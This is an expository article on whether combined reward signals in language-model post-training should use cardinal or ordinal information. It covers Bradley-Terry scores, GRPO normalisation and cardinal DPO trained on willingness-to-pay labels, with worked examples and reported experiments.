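# Cardinal and ordinal information in combining reward signals for AI alignment

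## What are cardinal and ordinal information, and where do training pipelines use them?

Ordinal information covers which of several things is better. Cardinal information also covers how much better, as a number whose differences have meaning. For example, the order in which runners finish a race is ordinal information, and their finishing times are cardinal information.

Economists and psychologists have long used this distinction, and it now matters in practice for training large language models. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward, and an update makes the high-reward responses more likely. The reward often combines several signals. One may come from a reward model, a network that has learned to score responses, usually from human comparisons.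 Another may come from a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Others may come from rubrics (lists of criteria that a response should meet) or automatic checks, such as running a program against its tests. Nearly all of these signals produce numbers, but some of the numbers give only an ordering. When two signals disagree about which response is better, the developer has to decide whether to weigh the sizes of the scores against each other or use only their order.

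### Admissible changes of scale

Cardinal and ordinal information differ in which changes to the numbers preserve them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales in this way. Its example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Ordinal information stays the same under every monotone transformation, meaning any change that keeps the order of the scores, even if it alters the gaps between them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore carry the same ordinal information as scores of 1, 2 and 300.

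Temperature in Celsius behaves differently. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees and from 20 to 30 degrees are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where both are 18 degrees. Squaring the Celsius readings would keep their order but turn the two equal steps into steps of 300 and 500. Meaningful differences therefore survive only a change of the form

$$x' = ax + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

that is, multiplication by a positive constant and a shift. Stevens called this an interval scale. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

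The distinction between cardinal and ordinal information matters when averaging scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of options whose scores are purely ordinal, 2 and 4 in one pair and 0 and 5 in the other. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, so the second pair now looks better. Stevens held that means and standard deviations strictly have no place on ordinal scales, and that they are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. But he did not want to ban them, because they often give useful results in practice. Much of the arithmetic that developers do with rewards is likewise accepted because it is useful, even though it is not strictly valid.

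Differences between values have meaning only if something observable determines them, and decision theory traditionally uses lotteries for this. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the traveller values lotteries by their expected value, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two scales hold the same information.

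A second traveller might give the same answers and still care far less about the outcome. The two sets of choices provide no common unit for comparing the travellers, and the same problem arises with two reward signals. Results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, establish what information each method of combination needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a sum of scores is meaningful when any change of scale must use the same multiplier $a$ for everyone, though the shift $b$ may differ from person to person. With reward signals, for example, adding 100 to every safety score raises every response's total by 100 and changes no comparison. Multiplying every safety score by 100 also preserves the information within the safety signal, but it makes safety determine almost every total.

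A rule that judges each response by its worst score requires levels to be comparable across signals, so that a 3 from one signal can count as lower than a 4 from another, but it does not require the size of the difference between scores to be meaningful. A rule that rejects every response with a negative score requires a meaningful zero.

### From judgments to scores

In a typical pipeline, developers collect comparisons or ratings, fit a reward model or prompt a judge, combine the signals, and update the policy. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. At each of these four steps, developers choose between using strength (cardinal information) and using only order (ordinal information).

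Annotators can rate a single response from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two responses. Many annotation forms fall in between, asking annotators to mark on a five- or eight-point scale how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most teams then discard the strength and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. One annotator's slight preference for a response then exactly cancels another annotator's strong preference for the alternative.

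When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to keep information about how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. The loss function included a margin that depended on this strength, and a larger margin pushed the reward model to set the two scores further apart. Lambert gives an example with marks from 1 to 5, where a chosen response with a 5 and a rejected one with a 2 would give a margin of 3. The Llama 3 team saw diminishing improvements from the margin and dropped it.

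One argument for dropping strengths is that people report them badly. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) notes that annotators use rating scales inconsistently and that their ratings drift toward the middle. In its analysis of HelpSteer3, a public dataset with several kinds of feedback on the same responses, binary choices held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregated preference, and scores added only a little. That test somewhat favours orderings because its target is an overall preference between two responses, not a trade-off between competing goals. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), however, reports that models trained with cardinal feedback received better preference ratings.

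The next step is to train a reward model, which usually learns from binary choices alone but gives every response a real-valued score. The spacing between scores comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The scores therefore represent strength of preference, even though no annotator reported it.

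Developers can prompt a judge for a score or for a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a specially trained judge that gives both kinds of answer. It gives each of two responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and it compares them with a ranking score from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this kind compares every pair of responses to a prompt, or 28 pairs for eight responses, and the pipeline then aggregates the results into one reward per response. Developers who aggregate comparisons this way must decide whether a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

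An automatic check on a mathematics problem marks each answer right or wrong. With only two values, the distinction between cardinal and ordinal information disappears, because any transformation that keeps 1 above 0 is just a multiplication and a shift. The distinction matters again when a second signal is added, such as a style score, because someone must then decide how much correctness is worth relative to style. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the related point that a deterministic check simplifies verification but does not settle what to reward or by how much.

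### Combining signals and updating the policy

The usual way to combine signals is a weighted sum. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}},$$

where the rubric reward is itself a weighted average of a judge's scores on separate criteria, and the other terms cover format, citation quality and tool use. The weights amount to exchange rates. A report that loses 0.5 on format can make up the loss with 0.2 on the rubric. That is a sensible bargain only if 0.2 on the rubric means roughly the same thing from one report to the next, and likewise 0.5 on format.

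Training pipelines often combine quite different signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) merges rubric-based, global and code-based scores into a single reward. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines rubric marks of 0 or 1 with continuous reward-model scores, and warns that in a direct sum the component with the larger numerical range outweighs smaller but critical ones. Developers can respond by rescaling each signal before adding it, as *GDPO* (2026) does, or by rank fusion, which uses only the order in which each signal places the responses. Ranks remove the raw units, but adding them still treats every step from one place to the next as equal, an assumption Stevens had already noticed in rank-order correlation.

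The last step changes the policy. The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy at the start of this training. The second term is the KL penalty, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is an average of rewards, so the objective relies on cardinal information even when there is only one signal.

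The solution makes the dependence exact. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the best policy in closed form, which in the notation above is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A one-point gap in score between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. Doubling every score raises this factor to about 55, as halving $\beta$ would, but adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap can shift a lot of probability, so minor errors in the reward can cause major errors in the policy.

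Many current pipelines compute their updates with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses. Each response $i$ gets an advantage, the number that says how strongly the training step should raise or lower its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards in the group. This is the reward's z-score within its group. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same advantages as 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the unit and the zero of the reward drop out. The spacing does not. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the third response has an advantage of about 0.45, and training makes it more likely. If the top reward is 10 instead of 4, the order is the same, but the third response now falls below the mean, its advantage is about −0.28,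 and training makes it less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also erases differences between prompts. Suppose a check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6. With four correct answers, each correct answer gets 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the advantages fall to 0.875 and 0.5. This weakens the push on hard prompts where only a few samples succeed, which can be the most instructive prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a more radical method, GOPO, which replaces the rewards in a group with their ranks.

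Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. With a single signal, this takes only ordinal information, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same response with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the model on the selected responses, which can be either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses each, taking the five highest scores overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. This is justified only if a 0.7 on one prompt is better than a 0.6 on another, which rankings within each prompt cannot establish.

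### A running example

In the following example, two reward models and a judge each score four responses to the same prompt. The reward models' scores have no fixed range, while the judge's scores run from 1 to 10.

| Response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model | Judge (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0.6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 | 7 |
| D | 2 | −0.2 | 5 |

Response A ranks first for helpfulness, C for safety, and B according to the judge, so best-of-N would return a different response depending on which signal it used.

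Order alone is enough to rule out D, because it scores below both B and C on every signal. A's negative safety score shows only that A came last of the four on safety. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, so the minus sign does not by itself show that A is unsafe.

The choice between A and B is harder. Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 5 points but raises safety by 1.6 points and the judge's score by 2. Whether B is better depends on how much a point on each score matters relative to the others, which the table doesn't show.

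## What does a Bradley–Terry reward score measure?

A Bradley–Terry score measures how often people would choose one response over another, on a logarithmic scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Reward modeling replaces players with responses and games with annotators' choices.

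For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model assumes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that an annotator prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The same formula read backwards turns yes-or-no choices into numbers. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_1$, the gap must be the log-odds of that share:

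$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, the gap between the two responses' scores is about 1. The model also assumes that gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should lead C by about 2 points and beat it 88% of the time.

To fit a reward model, developers minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

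where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. A comparison costs 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences.

In the running example, response A leads B by 5 points on helpfulness, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that more than 99% of annotators judging helpfulness would pick A. The safety reward model scores B 1.6 points higher, which predicts that 83% of annotators judging safety would pick B, but neither prediction determines which response to choose.

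### The missing zero and the missing unit

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant $c(x)$, and scores on different prompts are not comparable. Fang and colleagues state that a single constant remains only if chains of comparisons connect all the items. Same-prompt comparisons don't connect responses to different prompts. A trained network still produces definite score levels for every prompt, but annotators never judged those levels, which come from the network's architecture and training.

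The unit is just as arbitrary. Suppose annotators value a response at $u(x,y)$ and choose with random error of scale $s$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)}{s}\right).$$

Doubling every value and doubling $s$ gives exactly the same choices. Standard training sets $s = 1$, the special case that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives, so the fitted score is really

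$$r(x,y) = \frac{u(x,y)}{s} + c(x).$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the same quantity a "rationality coefficient", equal to $1/s$, and notes that choices alone cannot identify it. Estimating it requires a calibration reward function, which supplies some rewards whose values are already known. Researchers can also fix the unit by convention. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a user's weights on several rewards from pairwise choices and make the weights sum to 1, because the choices cannot separate the size of the weights from the noise.

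Two reward models fitted to different annotators therefore have different units, even if the annotators value the same things. Take two responses whose true values differ by 2. Careful annotators with $s = 0.5$ choose the better one 98% of the time, and the fitted gap is 4. Hurried annotators with $s = 2$ choose it 73% of the time, and the fitted gap is 1. In an unweighted sum, the first reward model would have four times the influence of the second. Giving careful annotators more influence may be reasonable because they are more reliable, but the same arithmetic also favours qualities that are easy to judge, such as politeness, over qualities that are hard to judge, such as factual accuracy.

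Noise can also vary within one group of annotators. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of representing noise with a single fixed coefficient, which assumes that people err only at random. It proposes varying the coefficient across comparisons, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less.

The spacing between scores depends on the shape of the assumed noise as well as its scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic curve. Each response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences follow a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model. Win rates of 73% and 98% correspond to gaps of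 0.99 and 3.89 under the logistic curve, and to 0.61 and 2.05 under the Gaussian one. Both curves give the same order, but the larger gap is 3.9 times the smaller under the logistic curve and 3.4 times under the Gaussian one, so changing the unit cannot make the two sets of gaps match.

### One comparison per pair

The examples so far have assumed that many people judge the same pair, as happens when the items are whole language models. Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. The average model therefore appears in more than 26,000 comparisons. Reward-model data are far sparser, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. This gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but estimating a separate score for each response requires at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

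When two responses are compared only once, the winner's observed win rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite gap between their scores. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that a finite best fit exists exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that beat something in the other. Two responses compared once cannot meet this condition because the loser has not beaten anything.

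Regularization, a penalty on extreme scores, keeps the gap finite. Suppose developers add $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores to the loss for one comparison. The best gap $d$ then satisfies

$$\lambda d = 2\sigma(-d),$$

which gives $d \approx 2.1$ for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $d \approx 3.9$ for $\lambda = 0.01$. The annotator's verdict is identical in both cases, and the penalty alone determines the size of the gap.

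A reward model computes every score from shared features of the text, so one comparison also affects the scores of similar responses. If responses that cite a source win 73% of otherwise even comparisons across the dataset, the network can learn to add about one point for a citation, even in responses that annotators saw once or never. The gaps between scores therefore reflect win rates among responses that the network treats as similar.

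Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted reward gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided the noise model is right, the true reward varies smoothly with known features of the text, and few comparisons are extremely lopsided. The last condition matters because large gaps are the hardest to measure. Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

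Gap sizes vary considerably between training runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, using a frozen Gemma 2B language model and fitting only the part that produces the score. On chat, safety and reasoning prompts, the ten models' scores for the same response had a variance of about 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 4 points. A further check showed that constant offsets between the models do not explain all of this spread, though differences in unit could explain part of it. Agreement on order on one dataset also does not guarantee agreement on another. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data.

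### How often is not how much

Even a perfectly measured win rate is a frequency, and importance is a different quantity. The following hypothetical responses each compete against a response with no flaw:

| Flaw | Share of comparisons lost | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the user's name wrong in the greeting | 98% | 3.9 |
| Recommends mixing cleaning products that release a toxic gas | 98% | 3.9 |
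| Gives a dangerous drug dose that most annotators miss | 55% | 0.2 |

The first two flaws are equally obvious, so they receive the same penalty. The third is at least as serious as the second but receives almost no penalty.

An option can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average score, even when every comparison is judged correctly. *AnyRank* (2026) compares options whose performance is directly measurable. One scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. Another averages 0.85 with much less variation. The first wins about 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, because its 1 beats anything lower, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks it higher. More data only reduces the statistical uncertainty in that ranking.

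With many annotators, the same effect favours majorities with mild preferences over minorities with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while the minority who need the grant lose a great deal if it is left out. Suppose 80% of users prefer omitting it by 1 unit and 20% prefer mentioning it by 10 units. Mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units on average, but Bradley–Terry scores omitting it 1.4 points higher. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that, unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the gap in value, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average gain.

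Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies the flaw that annotators miss. An even split of votes can mean that two responses are about equally good ("hard because close") or that they differ in a way that takes effort to notice ("hard because hidden"). Xing writes the log-odds that annotators choose $i$ over $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = d_{ij} + a_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j).$$

Here $R$ is the value annotators would assign after careful thought, $a_{ij}$ is the attention the comparison receives, and $d_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first response. If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, attention only changes the unit. If attention varies, a small $\ell_{ij}$ may come from a large difference in value that few people noticed.

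More votes of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose there are no defaults and attention can take any positive value. Then any scores that agree with the majority on every pair fit the data perfectly, because we can set $a_{ij} = \ell_{ij}/(R_i - R_j)$ whatever the gaps between the scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit as well as 300, 2 and 1. The win rates therefore determine only the order of the scores, not the sizes of the gaps. If defaults are unrestricted too, the win rates do not determine the order either.

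### When the fitted order is wrong

Variable attention can also reverse the order, even when every majority is right. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators see B's advantage over C easily, but A's advantage over either only with effort. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the log-odds are

$$\ell_{AB} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{AC} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{BC} = 5\varepsilon.$$

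No set of scores can reproduce these numbers. If A leads B by $\varepsilon$ and B leads C by $5\varepsilon$, then A should lead C by $6\varepsilon$, and it leads by only $\varepsilon$. Training finds a compromise anyway. When all three pairs are equally common and the log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit. With C's score set to 0, it minimizes

$$(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_B - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

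Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$, so

$$r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon, \qquad r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon.$$

B scores higher than A, although A is better and a majority prefers A to B. The large, easily seen gap between B and C raises B's score. The reversal also occurs when the log-odds are not tiny. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, solving the full problem gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11.

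This result occurs because Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses exactly by their average win rate against the other candidates. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 88% of the time, for a higher average of 64%. This average is called the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule.

The proof is short. At the best fit, changing any one score cannot reduce the loss, which requires for every response $y$ that

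$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn competitor. The right side is the Borda score, and the left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. The predicted rate rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

The theorem applies to one prompt at a time and assumes that scores are fitted to the true population win rates for all pairs, as if from unlimited data. Both responses in each pair must come from the same distribution, and the fit must be able to give each response any score. A finite best fit must also exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who prove a version for uniformly sampled pairs, guarantee this by penalizing squared scores.

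The ranking depends on how often each pair is compared and which candidates are included. If annotators compared B with C only a tenth as often as the other two pairs, the least-squares fit would give A about $1.4\varepsilon$ and B about $0.8\varepsilon$, restoring the correct order. Adding a near-copy of B to the example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ lowers B's average win rate to 59.4%, just below A's 59.9%, because B only ties with its copy. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. To use it, developers must first decide which responses count as similar.

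Real reward models don't meet the condition that every response can take any score, because their scores all depend on shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, when a reward model is linear in fixed features of the text, the fitted model can score response B above response A even though every annotator prefers A. This can happen when the parameters that best fit the other comparisons give B the higher score.

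Many pipelines reduce repeated votes on a pair to the majority verdict before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the ranking, and responses are then ordered by how many majority contests they win. In Xing's example, discarding the margins, which had measured how visible the differences were, restores the right order because A wins two contests and B wins one.

Real votes show the same kind of inconsistency, but it is small. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. Cycles that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone ($p = 0.008$). The votes combine many prompts and annotators, which can create cycles even when every annotator is attentive. They also compare whole models, so they do not show how often reward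 models misorder individual responses.

### Training for order alone

Since the gaps are hard to interpret, developers could require only that a reward model rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues call this goal order consistency, meaning that for any two responses, the one with the higher true reward should get the higher score. They argue that a reward model needs to be correct only up to a monotone transformation, and that Bradley–Terry training is one of several ways to achieve this.

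Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that treats the two responses in a comparison as separate examples, labelling the chosen one a win and the rejected one a loss. It learns to predict whether a response will win, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Since a response's chance of beating a random competitor is its Borda score, the classifier and an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit rank responses in the same order in the ideal case. The classifier would therefore also place B above A in Xing's example.

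Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using one Bradley–Terry network and two classifiers, one a similar network and the other based on decision trees. They used six language models (two sizes of Gemma and one Llama 3 model, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models served as simulated annotators, with errors more likely when two responses had similar rewards. The runs varied the error rate from 5% to 38%, the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, and how response pairs were chosen. To test each trained reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 responses, then scored the pick with the reward model that had served as annotator.

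The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry training, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. These comparisons also link prompts to each other, which same-prompt data don't, but human annotators may find it harder than a simulated annotator does to compare answers to unrelated questions.

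The test suits the argument for order because best-of-N selection with one signal ignores the gaps between scores, while training with a KL penalty depends on them. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ in Xing's example, the Bradley–Terry fit and the classifier rank all three responses in the same order, but the fit puts B 1.11 points above C and the classifier puts it 1.62 points above. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.5$, training on the Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the odds of B over C by about 9, and training on the classifier's scores multiplies them by about 26.

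## What is lost when only orderings are collected?

An ordering of the responses to each prompt does not show how much one prompt matters relative to another. Training needs that information, because a policy that improves on some prompts often gets worse on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove that no training method can always find the developer's preferred policy from orderings alone.

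### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer with preferences over whole policies, so it does not rely on disagreement between people. The developer collects any number of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt is better. A training method uses them to select one policy from a feasible set, such as all policies close enough to the starting one. Whitfill and Slocum show that no method selects the developer's favourite policy for every feasible set and every possible preference.

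Their proof needs only two policies that differ on two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a drug dose and the other for a cover letter. Policy 1 gives the better dose, and policy 2 writes the better letter. Two developers agree about both comparisons but value the improvements differently:

| | Value of the better dose | Value of the better letter | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Policy 1 |
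| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Policy 2 |

Both developers supply identical comparisons, so any method selects the same policy for both, and one of them gets the wrong policy. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because those would be identical too.

A further result in the paper identifies the missing information. If the developer's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, then some reward function $r$ represents them through the total

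$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and any other function that does so has the form $a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$ with $a > 0$. Each prompt can have its own shift $b(x)$, but all prompts must share the multiplier $a$. The arbitrary level of Bradley–Terry scores on each prompt is therefore harmless for this purpose. Developers lack a common unit across prompts.

The theorem assumes that every label matches the true preference. If annotators make random errors, repeated comparisons also yield Bradley–Terry gaps, but these gaps reflect how often annotators prefer one option to another, not how much the difference matters.

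Orderings are also enough when one feasible policy is best on every prompt. To see whether real training involves trade-offs between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of those increases may come from imperfect training rather than conflict between prompts.

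### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum address this loss by asking annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay and use it to measure how strongly people want goods. Because the amounts are all in money, different improvements can be compared. If an annotator would pay five dollars for the correct dose and one dollar for the better letter, the first improvement is worth five times as much to that annotator as the second.

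Let $w_i$ be the amount an annotator would pay to move from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$. The reward model then minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

which is an ordinary regression of score differences on payments. If the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, and the payments are accurate, maximizing the average fitted reward always selects the developer's preferred policy.

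The same labels work with DPO, which applies the closed-form solution for the best policy in reverse. Any policy $\pi$ implies a reward gap between two responses:

$$d_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Ordinary DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(d_i)$, and cardinal DPO minimizes $(d_i - w_i)^2$. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every gap $d_i$ is 0. The ordinary loss then has a slope of −0.5 in $d_i$ for every pair, which gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a vital one. The squared loss has a slope of $-2w_i$, so a pair with a payment $w_i$ of 5 gets 50 times the weight of a pair with a payment of 0.1.

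Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 payment judgments on response pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than only making a choice. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, one response was a full answer about data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both responses accurately explained the term "nuclear family".

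To check whether the payments were just noise, the researchers trained models with both forms of DPO and compared the implied reward gaps with the payments on held-out pairs. Cardinal DPO's squared error was 55.92% lower. This shows that the payments are partly predictable from the text, but the comparison favours cardinal DPO because it was trained on payments and minimized the same kind of error.

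They also observe that the payments follow a more sharply peaked distribution than the logistic one, and they count this against the Bradley–Terry model. That evidence is weak because the model makes an assumption about the noise in choices between two given responses and does not restrict how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

### Tests of cardinal DPO

The most direct test used two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which policy they preferred overall. Each training method produced a weighting of the two policies, which counted as correct if it favored the one the annotator preferred. Cardinal DPO was correct in 90.27% of 401 trials, and ordinary DPO in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where cardinal DPO was correct 91.67% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.33%. These add up to more than 100% because ties counted as correct for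 both. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this test and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the difference.

A larger test replaced annotators with a reward model whose scores served as the true values. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between two scores, while ordinary DPO received only its sign. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The advantage came mainly from pairs with large score differences. However, the cardinal labels had no noise and used the same scale as the final evaluation, neither of which is possible with human payments. The gaps between the reward model's scores also need not reflect how much the differences matter to people.

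The last test used the same kind of model, trained on the human payments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the held-out pairs by whether the better response was better in substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
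| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

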